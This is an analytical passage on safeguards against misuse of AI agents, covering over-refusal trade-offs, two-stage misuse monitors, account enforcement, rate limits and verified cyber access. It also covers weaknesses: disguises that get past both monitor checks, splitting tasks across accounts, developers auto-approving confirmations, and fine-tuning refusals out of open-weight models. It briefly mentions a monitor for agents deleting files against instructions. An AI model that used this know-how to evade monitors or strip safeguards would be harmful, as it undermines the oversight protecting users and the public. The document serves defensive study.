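Sonnet 5 would stop about three more malicious requests and fail about 820 more honest ones. Even if half of all requests were malicious, the additional honest requests it failed would outnumber the additional malicious ones it stopped by more than two to one. Anthropic chose these requests because they are hard to judge, so honest requests in everyday coding should fail much less often, and some of the failures may have causes other than refusal. But Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses more honest ones.

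The calculation gives every error the same weight, although some do far more harm than others. If one of the three extra requests would have shut down a hospital's computers, blocking it might justify annoying 820 programmers. Annoying that many to stop a fake review would be absurd. Providers take the possible damage into account to some extent. Because Claude Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it improves its classifiers, the automated filters that decide what to block. As a result, some honest security workers will probably have requests blocked.

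Better training can reduce both kinds of error, as it did for o3 Operator and GPT-6 Astra, but it can't reduce the errors caused by a ban on a whole class of tasks. Duet refuses every request to move money between a user's own accounts, however accurately it interprets the request. Most people can make the transfer themselves in a few minutes with their bank's app. The refusal is a bigger loss for someone who can't easily use a keyboard or mouse and relies on an agent for these tasks.

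In return, the provider gets a rule that applies whatever reason the user gives. This is a good trade-off for bank transfers, where the loss can be large and hard to reverse, and most honest users have another way to do the task. It would be a poor one for email, because an agent that can't send messages is of little use to an office.

The benefit of a refusal also depends on what the user can do without the agent. If the agent won't send the staff list, the manager can email it herself in less than a minute. A fraudster who wants to talk to 1,000 victims at once can't replace the agent so easily, and neither can someone who wants to break into a company but doesn't know how. A refusal may end their attempts unless they find another model that will do the work.

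## Monitoring, account enforcement and verified access

A model deciding whether to refuse a task can use only the conversation, including any false story the user tells. The provider can see more because requests from every account pass through its systems. It can use safeguards that a malicious user can't turn off by clicking "approve", such as monitoring this traffic with a separate program, restricting accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests, and limiting the most sensitive help to people who have verified their identity.

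### How a two-stage monitor works

A monitor is a separate automated system that reads requests, actions or outputs and can flag or block them. OpenAI built one for ChatGPT agent in case the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It covers all of the agent's traffic and checks the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer in each turn of a conversation.

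In the first stage, a fast classifier checks only whether the text is about biology and lets other topics through. Text about biology goes to the second stage, a slower reasoning model that compares the response with OpenAI's list of biological threats. The list separates help with weapons, detailed help that could serve either medicine or an attack, and general scientific explanation. The system blocks responses that are too dangerous to show.

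OpenAI measured each stage's recall (the share of relevant cases that the monitor flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Anything about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning model, on hard cases | Dangerous biological help | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The first stage saves computing power. Suppose 20,000 of a million messages concern biology. At the rates in the table, the classifier passes on about 26,000 messages, of which 19,200 are about biology. The slow model then processes less than 3% of the traffic.

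Errors in the two stages have different consequences. If the classifier wrongly flags a recipe as biology, the reasoning model checks it unnecessarily and the user probably notices nothing. If the classifier misses a dangerous message, the second stage never checks it. OpenAI therefore set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. A false alarm in the second stage blocks a harmless answer, and more than a third of that stage's flags in the test were false. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous conversations, and acknowledges that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

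The second-stage figures come from deliberately hard cases, including conversations that an earlier version of the monitor had misclassified, so ordinary dangerous requests may be easier to catch. But both stages must flag a harmful message to block it, and $0.960 \times 0.838$ is only about 0.80.

### Later monitors and their blind spots

OpenAI now uses the same two-stage design for cybersecurity as well as for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the recall of the whole system on a difficult test set:

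| Subject | User's prompt | Model's output | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Checking at two points helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. They caught 80.6%, assuming that figure counts conversations caught at either point, so a conversation that got past one check usually got past the other too. A second check adds little protection if the same disguise gets past both. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the monitors.

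OpenAI also introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, which look for patterns in the model's internal calculations while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI kept this system for higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. The two-stage monitor also covers dots, the always-on agents. In OpenAI's tests, it blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity by dots, compared with 85% in Codex.

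Astra also has a separate monitor for misalignment, which reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is acting outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It can pause the agent, but in some products the user can review the explanation and let the agent resume. Like other intent checks, it guards against agent error but not a malicious user.

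Neither monitor would stop the manager's email. A staff list has nothing to do with biology or hacking, so the first stage of the misuse monitor would not flag it, and the misalignment monitor would find that the agent had followed its instructions. Providers have other systems for ordinary misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at the same time, each designed to detect a particular kind of violation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt that change how it responds or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response entirely. But the manager's request contains no sign of misuse for a classifier to detect.

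A monitor also misses activity outside its view, such as what a user does in takeover mode. The activity it does see can be ambiguous, which is partly why the monitors in Tian and colleagues' study averaged only 77% accuracy. OpenAI reports that UK government testers have defeated safeguards of this kind.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious tasks are probably a small share of what people ask agents to do, so individual alarms are unreliable. Suppose users give an agent a million tasks, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor with 84% recall flags 84 of them. If it also flags 1% of the honest tasks, that adds 9,999 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 120 is correct.

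In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r \times b}{r \times b + a \times (1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $a$ is the false-alarm rate and $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of tasks that are malicious. With $r = 0.84$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.0001$, the precision is 0.8%. The precision of 64.7% in OpenAI's test can't be carried over to real traffic, because it depends on how many dangerous conversations the test set contained. For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest task in 12,000.

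The 1% is an assumption, but safeguards in use have had error rates of that size on difficult subjects. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested OpenAI's models on biology questions with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and 1% of the harmless ones. Astra, a newer model, refused more of the dangerous requests (82.9%) but also more of the harmless ones (4.7%). Because these were biology questions, the share of harmless requests refused across all tasks should be much lower.

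The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. Only a severe danger would justify blocking 10,000 honest tasks in a million. If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours. Closing an account after a single alarm would penalize users for about 119 honest tasks for every malicious one.

OpenAI has tried to make wrongful blocks less disruptive. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for previous models, but they also hinder honest users. In ChatGPT and Codex, these users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is a good compromise when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill, but it would be useless against harassment, which requires little skill.

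### Judging accounts instead of tasks

A provider can make alarms more informative by counting them for each account. Suppose every account gives the agent 20 tasks, and the provider looks more closely at any account with three or more alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance that an honest account reaches three is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k \times 0.99^{20-k} \approx 0.001$$

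or about one in 1,000. An account with 20 malicious tasks, each with an 84% chance of an alarm, is almost certain to reach three.

The million tasks would come from 50,000 accounts. If five of these accounts submitted all 100 malicious tasks, the provider would flag those five and about 50 honest ones. About one flagged account in 11 would be malicious, compared with one flagged task in 120. Staff would review about 55 accounts instead of 10,000 tasks.

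This assumes that alarms are independent and that each person has one account, neither of which is quite true. An honest security tester may trigger the monitor repeatedly because the work resembles an attack. The table shows how much the result depends on what an account does, assuming a 30% false-alarm rate for the tester.

| Account with 20 tasks | Chance of three or more alarms |
|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary work | 0.1% |
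| Honest security tester | 96% |
| One malicious task, 19 ordinary ones | 1.3% |
| Three malicious tasks, 17 ordinary ones | 65% |
| 20 malicious tasks | over 99.9% |

The security tester is almost as likely to be flagged as the persistent attacker. A person who misuses the agent once will probably not be flagged, and that includes the manager, even if the monitor could recognise her email. A malicious user can also spread 20 tasks over ten accounts, two on each, so that no account can reach three alarms.

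Counting suspicious requests works best against misuse that takes many steps. When OpenAI studied how someone might use its models to make a biological weapon, it concluded that the person would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. That gives the provider many chances to notice, even if it misses some individual requests.

### Harm that appears only across sessions

Counting alarms doesn't help if no single task triggers one. An agency that posts fake restaurant reviews might ask its agent for one review per session, each under a different name. Each request looks like a real customer's review to a monitor that reads only one session.

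Anthropic monitors computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity with a method called hierarchical summarization. A system first writes a short summary of each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to look for account-level problems. The summary of one session might read "posted a five-star review of a restaurant". If the account posts 300 such reviews under 300 names, the pattern is obvious when the summaries are analysed together. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of what this method can reveal.

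A summary can also leave out the details that would reveal harm. If the manager called the stranger her accountant, "Sent the staff list to the accountant" would accurately summarize her request without showing that the recipient was a stranger. Reviewing summaries therefore detects repeated or large-scale misuse much more easily than a single harmful act that sounds ordinary.

Tests before the release of Anthropic's computer-use tool showed that it could increase the production and distribution of spam. Partly for this reason, Anthropic prepared new detection methods and the option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Disabling the tool is narrower than a ban, because the person can still use Claude to write or answer questions, but not to operate a computer.

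OpenAI warns that a user of Astra can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. To help detect cyber abuse of this kind, the company has given its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Steps spread across several companies' products remain hard to connect, because each company sees only the steps taken in its own products.

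### Privacy

To find patterns across sessions, a provider must keep records of what people do. Records of agent use can be unusually revealing. A user who lets an agent sort their inbox, rather than asking a chatbot for help with one email, may expose messages from hundreds of people who never agreed to it. The staff list contains every employee's address, so a provider that stores it to catch the manager would create another copy of information that needs protecting.

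Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, which limit monitoring because the provider keeps none of their data. OpenAI notes that its privacy commitments sometimes prevent its misalignment monitor from giving a detailed explanation for stopping a conversation. Some requests from developers also arrive without a lasting identifier. The monitor can still check each one, but it can't link them into a single history or automatically pause the conversation.

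A provider can study general trends with less intrusion. Anthropic has a tool, which it describes as privacy-preserving, that groups conversations into broad topics and can show that a kind of misuse is spreading. But to restrict the person responsible, the provider has to link the activity to an account, which reduces the user's privacy. If software does most of the reading, fewer people see private material, but with 84% recall and many false alarms, some human review of honest users' work is hard to avoid.

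### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much an account can do in a given time, regardless of the user's intent, so a user can't get around it by lying about their purpose. It also gives the slower safeguards time to work.

Suppose again that a fraudster gains $300 from one message in 1,000. An agent that sends one message a minute, day and night, sends 10,080 in a week and earns about $3,000. If the provider allows 50 messages a day and takes a week to close the account, the fraudster sends 350 and can expect to earn about $105. More generally, the harm before a ban is at most

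$$\text{harm} = L \times T \times h$$

where $L$ is the daily limit, $T$ is the number of days before the provider acts and $h$ is the average harm per message. Halving the limit helps as much as detecting the fraud in half the time.

Under the same limit, a charity that has done nothing wrong would need eight days to email its 400 members. The manager, who needs only one email, would never notice the limit. A fraudster with 20 accounts could send 1,000 messages a day, so a limit per account protects people only if accounts are hard to get. This is why Google had such an effect on the market for Gmail accounts when it required verification by text message.

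### From closer monitoring to bans

When an account passes a certain level of cyber risk, OpenAI may examine it further, first with automated systems and in some cases with human reviewers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for verified access, or restrict the most advanced cyber capabilities. In more serious cases, it may suspend or ban the account.

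The range makes sense because the evidence can be unreliable. In the example with 55 flagged accounts, an immediate ban would shut out 50 honest people to remove five malicious ones. Closer monitoring would reduce the privacy of the 50 but let them continue to work, and further requests from the other five would probably reveal their intent. Those five can do harm in the meantime, so a provider has reason to act sooner when the possible damage is severe.

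Intent matters more in account enforcement than in a check on a single task. OpenAI may act against dual-use work, which can serve both defence and attack, if it sees signs of malice or a pattern escalating towards harm. A single search for a weakness in a program is weak evidence of malice, but repeated attempts to chain several weaknesses into an attack after the model has refused are more suspicious. However, OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work.

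According to the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, these measures also cover biology and chemistry. OpenAI also lets developers who serve many people attach a safety identifier to each user's requests. If one customer of a travel website misuses the site's agent, OpenAI can act against that customer instead of cutting off the whole website. For high-risk accounts, Astra's stricter refusal setting blocks most dual-use cyber tasks the model would normally allow.

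OpenAI says it may notify the police in extreme cases when someone tries to use ChatGPT agent to create a biological threat. Unlike a ban, a police report can affect what the person does outside OpenAI's products.

### Wrongful bans and new accounts

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports how many accounts the company banned in the second half of 2024 and how often it reversed a ban. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) covers the first half of 2025.

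| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |

In both periods, Anthropic overturned about 0.14% of its bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because only about one banned account in 20 appealed in 2025, and fewer did in 2024. About 2.9% of the 2025 appeals succeeded. If the same share of all bans that year were mistaken, there would be close to 20,000 mistaken bans, compared with the 1,000 or so that Anthropic overturned. That estimate is probably too high, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, and many of those who didn't appeal may have been spammers who moved on. But the estimate would rise if Anthropic failed to recognise some of its mistakes when it reviewed appeals.

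The figures don't measure misuse of agents, or even misuse in general. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one reason for a ban, along with breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. The same total may therefore include both a fraudster and a student who signed up while travelling.

To appeal a ban by Anthropic, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic warns that its replies currently take longer than normal. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* tells users to appeal through a link in the email they received. A slow appeal matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a small business may rely on the agent to answer customers or pay suppliers. Warnings and partial restrictions give honest users a chance to explain before they lose access.

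A malicious user may not bother to appeal a ban, because opening a new account is easier. OpenAI tries to detect people who return under another name, and Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, but neither can prevent every return. The user may buy someone else's account, or steal one whose long, harmless history gives the provider little reason for suspicion. A ban therefore works best when a new account costs more than the user can earn before the next ban. Identity checks raise that cost, but requiring a passport from every customer would burden millions of honest people to hinder a few malicious ones.

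### Verified access

With verified access, a provider gives wider permissions only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Only people who need sensitive help have to go through identity checks. Verified access also addresses the case of the security tester in the earlier table, whose honest work looks so much like an attack that a monitor alone can't tell the two apart.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Project Glasswing first gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software early access to the company's most capable model, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Claude Fable 5 then made the model available to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked. Anthropic now runs a wider scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent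 is Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak access, which has two levels according to OpenAI's guide for applicants.

| Level | Who can apply | Main work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents, testing fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced, authorised security tests and vulnerability research |
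| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they use security controls such as multi-factor authentication. At the higher levels, a company's own red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, must also show that the company has a real security programme and that the team has relevant experience. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in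 advance. This approval keeps one person from acting alone, provided that the approver is honest and the team tells Anthropic the truth.

Verified access can greatly change what a model will do. OpenAI tested Astra on creating proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a weakness. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test with a broad range of cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so the access still had substantial limits.

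OpenAI has since narrowed what Blue unlocks, asking for more proof before it relaxes the same safeguards on more capable models. For Astra, users with Blue now get reduced refusals only if they belong to an organisation also approved for Red. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they need Red itself. An independent researcher can still get reduced refusals on less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol.

### What stays forbidden

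Anthropic and OpenAI still restrict what verified users can do. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Both companies still apply their usage policies and keep some automated blocks active.

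The companies also try to stop approved users from passing their access on. OpenAI forbids them to resell it or route other people's requests through it. A security firm that Anthropic has approved to serve customers may not let those customers instruct the model or see its raw output. Without such rules, one honest-looking company could give access to people who would fail the checks themselves. Enforcement still depends on the provider noticing violations, which is one reason Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain data.

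This creates a conflict for organisations with the most sensitive work. A hospital may want the best tools to protect patient records but be unwilling to let another company store details of its weaknesses. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations already exempt for its most capable models, and plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud systems they control. According to an October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, so verified users give up some privacy in exchange for fewer refusals.

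### Who the checks leave out

Verification can be quick. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a block in Claude Code, then approval a few days after the application. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

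A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if its business registration is at least a year old and at least two of its testers hold professional certificates. A talented person who works alone can't apply for that level. Anthropic also considers the country an organisation operates in, including whether someone could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable signs of risk, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular applicant is honest.

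A criminal could still steal an approved user's account, and an employee of a respected firm could still attack a system without permission. OpenAI plans for both the theft of trusted accounts and work outside an approved scope. It requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. This makes theft harder but doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who has to be caught by monitoring.

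Both programmes also rely on legitimate users being able to show why they need dangerous help. Security testers can point to an employer, a certificate or a contract, but most everyday misuse involves requests that no such evidence would separate from legitimate ones. For example, a manager could send a staff list to her accountant or to a man trying to track down one of her employees. If the provider verified her name, her company and her right to use the mailbox, the results would be the same in both cases.

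## When the malicious party configures or runs the agent

The manager uses a finished app, so the provider decides when the agent asks for her approval, what the model refuses and whether her account stays open. A developer who builds a program on the provider's model makes some of these decisions instead, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine makes all of them.

The formula for the agent's next action, $a_t = \pi(p, x_t, g, \ldots)$, shows which parts each person controls. The manager writes the goal $g$. A developer can also write the system prompt $p$ and the program that captures the screenshots $x_t$. A person with an open-weight model also controls the model $\pi$.

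| Safeguard | Consumer using the provider's app | Developer using the programming interface | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations | User answers them and can loosen some | Developer can adjust them and let a program answer | Only if that person wants them |
| Takeover and watch mode | Provider controls them | Developer has to build them | Only if that person wants them |
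| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain, but are easier to get around | Remain until someone retrains the model |
| Provider's monitors | Remain | Remain | None |
| Provider's rate limits and bans | Remain | Remain | None |
| Defences of websites and banks | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Some products let consumers switch off confirmations for routine actions, but only the provider can change what the agent refuses to do, how it is monitored or which websites are blocked.

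### What a developer can change

In March 2025, OpenAI gave selected developers access to Operator's model through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to a model without going through the provider's app. OpenAI added the new risks to Operator's system card. Some of these risks arose even with honest developers, because the model was less reliable outside the browser and a prompt injection could do more damage on a person's own computer. Malicious developers could also run spam or fraud at greater volume, and they could edit the system message, which increased the danger from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse.

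OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, so a lie in the system message may work better than the same lie in the goal. If a dishonest developer built the manager's agent for her, the system message could list the stranger as the company's accountant, and the agent would handle every later request on that assumption. The developer's program also takes the screenshots, so it could cover the owner's name on a stolen mailbox before the model sees the image. A monitor that reads the same image would miss the name too.

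The API also removes the human time that confirmations cost. An approval that takes a person five seconds costs about 0.7 cents at $5 an hour, but a developer's program can reply "yes" whenever the model asks, for almost nothing. The model itself then becomes the larger expense. In March 2026, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text or its equivalent in an image. If sending one message takes 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which is only a guess, it costs

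$$20{,}000 \times \frac{2.50}{10^6} + 500 \times \frac{15}{10^6} = 0.0575$$

or almost 6 cents, about eight times as much as the approval. Spam that earns a tiny fraction of a cent per email could never pay for that. A fraud that earns $300 per victim could, with one success in about 5,200 messages. Cheaper models therefore help a fraudster more than the removal of confirmations does.

OpenAI responded to the new risks with several measures, most of which help only a developer who wants to be careful. It carried over Operator's checks for prompt injections and sensitive websites, which warn the developer early, and supplied a ready-made isolated environment for running the agent. A malicious developer can ignore the warnings and run the agent elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for jailbreaks, large-scale misuse and suspicious patterns, and gave access to a limited group first.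 These two measures don't depend on the developer's cooperation. After testers acted as developers, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards helped but that "developer misuse" remained possible.

For a while, the model's limited ability also made misuse harder. In March 2025 it completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer. A year later, GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test on which people scored 72.4%. A malicious developer can now expect an agent to complete most of the tasks it doesn't refuse.

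### Why developers can adjust confirmations

Until GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model, and it applied to every product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model now follows a platform-level policy that OpenAI writes for high-risk actions and a second policy that each developer can write for their own product. OpenAI says developers can use this to suit "different levels of risk tolerance".

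Letting developers decide when an agent asks for confirmation makes sense if confirmations are meant to protect the developer's users rather than restrain the developer, because the developer usually knows better than OpenAI which mistakes would hurt those users. A travel company may want its agent to ask before every booking, since a wrong date would leave the customer without the flight they need. A company that tests its own website with fake customers and money has nobody to protect, so its agent can place a thousand test orders without asking.

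Large legitimate jobs would also be impractical without this freedom. One customer that OpenAI quotes tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites of homeowners' associations and property tax offices. One five-second approval per site would have taken about 42 hours.

Even an honest developer may have the agent ask for confirmation less often than customers would like, because each prompt gives them a chance to abandon a purchase. The platform-level policy limits this, and OpenAI kept the same two-part arrangement in GPT-5.5. Adopting this arrangement doesn't seem to have made the models less careful. GPT-5.4 asked for confirmation in 94% of general cases, the same as GPT-5.2, and before every financial transaction in the test. However, these scores don't measure how well the models resist a developer who tells them to stop asking.

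Even if the model resists every attempt by the developer to override a platform-level confirmation, the question still goes to the developer's program, which can answer it. The confirmation fails for the same reason that an ordinary one fails against a malicious user: the malicious party can give the approval. The only platform rules that would stop the developer are those that make the model refuse.

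A developer can also turn an agent against the people who use it. For example, an app might promise to find unused subscriptions in a customer's mailbox but secretly forward bank statements to the developer. The customer would object if asked, but the developer controls what appears on the screen, so the app can approve the model's confirmation request without showing it to the customer. Customers then depend on the model refusing and on the provider noticing what the app does.

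### Agents without a provider

Most of the safeguards disappear when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine. Confirmation prompts and watch mode are features of the software around the model, and a person who writes that software can leave them out. A ban has no effect because there is no account to close. The company that trained the model can't monitor the requests, since they never reach its servers. It also can't withdraw copies already downloaded, so releasing a safer version later protects only against misuse by people who choose to install it.

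If someone rents the hardware, the hosting company can still close their account after complaints. But the company normally sees their network traffic and whether they pay their bills, not the instructions they give to a model.

Trained refusals are the only safeguard left on the model's side, because they are part of the parameters that the person downloads. Having the parameters also makes the refusals easy to weaken. Training on examples adjusts a model's parameters until it is likely to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the parameters can continue the training with examples in which the model complies. This takes some technical skill and computing power, but far less than training a model from scratch, and one person can share the modified model with everyone else.

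Many attackers won't need to. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer than one in ten harmful computer tasks in the terminal. A person who can choose among several models can also pick the one that refuses least, so the share of harm that refusals prevent is roughly

$$f = \min(f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_n)$$

where $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the refusal rates of the models good enough for the job. One company's careful training does little here if another capable model complies.

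How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.5. All three models are now old, but the comparison suggests that refusals in the best closed models delay some attackers by months, and the most difficult attacks for longer.

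### Cheap open models and resold access

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model search for weaknesses and break in. The frameworks' makers intended them for authorised security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Artex is the framework attracting the most attention. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

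The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to such frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker with an open model needs no provider. Resellers sell access to a provider's model, for example through accounts they have stolen or opened under false names.

Resold access leaves more safeguards in place because requests still pass through the provider's systems, where the model can refuse them and a monitor can block them. Resale weakens account enforcement most, because the account is in the name of the reseller or a theft victim, and the buyer can continue on another account after a ban. However, an account shared by ten attackers triggers more alerts than any one of them would alone, so the provider may close it sooner. The buyers then share the cost of replacing it.

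The NCSC's account also gives reasons to think these agents can be stopped. According to Martin, the agency found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. But the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier framework, and established good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The organisation under attack is responsible for following that practice, and can do so without knowing which model the attacker uses.

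### Logins and limits on bulk activity

Suppose a criminal has 100,000 stolen pairs of email addresses and passwords and wants to know which ones work at an online shop. If the criminal runs their own agent and it tries one pair every two seconds, it will finish in about 56 hours, and nothing on the agent's side will stop it.

The shop can limit login attempts. If it allows ten per internet address per day and the criminal controls 100 addresses, a search that needs 100,000 attempts takes 100 days, which gives the shop plenty of time to notice the failed logins. More addresses would speed up the search, but they cost money. The limit could also lock out honest customers, because everyone in a large office may share one address and a few people who forget their passwords could use up the day's attempts.

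A second factor helps even when the criminal has the right password. The shop sends a code to the owner's phone or asks for a security key that the owner carries. This check is independent of the criminal, who has neither the phone nor the key. But a criminal can persuade the owner to read out a code, and an agent could hold that conversation with many owners at once. A security key resists this better because it responds only to the real website and gives the owner nothing to read out.

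Neither defence affects people who misuse their own accounts. The manager passes every login check because the mailbox is hers, and one email is not bulk activity. The café owner's ten reviews are also too few to count as bulk activity, but a review site can make each one harder to post by accepting reviews only from people who booked a table. Ten fake reviews would then require ten bookings, and the site could apply this rule without knowing whether a person or an agent typed them.

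### Agents that identify themselves

A website could set better limits if it knew which visitors were agents and who ran them. An agent can state its name in each request, but any other program can state the same name. Web Bot Auth addresses this problem by letting websites verify signed requests from bots. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks each signature against the public key. Another program can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

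OpenAI published a guide for shops alongside ChatGPT Wallet, its payment system for agents. In it, OpenAI asks sites to set up their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth so that honest purchases get through (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Many shops spent years tuning their defences to stop automated checkouts, and now have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones.

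A valid signature identifies the company behind the agent, but not the user or the user's intentions. If the café owner posts her reviews through a well-known agent, they arrive with a valid signature. The review site can still use the signature to identify the provider and report the requests. The provider may be able to trace them to an account and compare them with the account's other activity.

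A person who runs their own malicious agent can leave out the signature that would identify it and have it operate an ordinary browser, so that it looks like a human visitor. Sites can respond by treating unidentified agents more strictly, for example by giving them lower limits, asking for a second factor or refusing to let them open accounts. An attacker then has to choose between using a signature that someone can trace and carrying out a slower, more expensive attack.

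This reply is correct but incomplete, because the site first has to recognise an unidentified agent. A missing signature isn't enough, since ordinary people don't sign their requests either. Suppose a shop has 100,000 unsigned visits a day, and 200 of them come from malicious agents posing as people. If the shop's software flags 90% of these agents and 1% of the people, it flags 180 agents and 998 people. Asking all of them for a code by text message would be a tolerable nuisance, but blocking them would turn away almost a thousand customers a day.

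Stricter treatment would also hurt honest people who run their own agents, perhaps because they don't want a company to read their email. These people could sign requests with their own keys, but attackers could too, so a site would have to treat an unfamiliar key much like a new account and extend trust gradually.

Some companies block agents altogether. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking agents. A blanket ban is easier to enforce against agents that identify themselves than against those that pretend to be people. If many sites banned agents that identify themselves, honest users would have a reason to prefer agents that hide, and a missing signature would no longer be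 a useful warning sign. Identification works best if sites give identified agents easier access.

### ChatGPT Wallet and the dishonest cardholder

Shops and banks can also check for misuse when an agent makes a payment. OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and is offering it first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

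The wallet shows the user the order, its price and the card to be charged, and asks for a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. Pogorelec explains that the payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent and the shop receive only the token, and the charge goes to the real card.

This protects an honest cardholder from malicious websites as well as from thieves. A website may trick the agent into starting a purchase, but the cardholder still has to approve it, and the agent has no real card number to leak.

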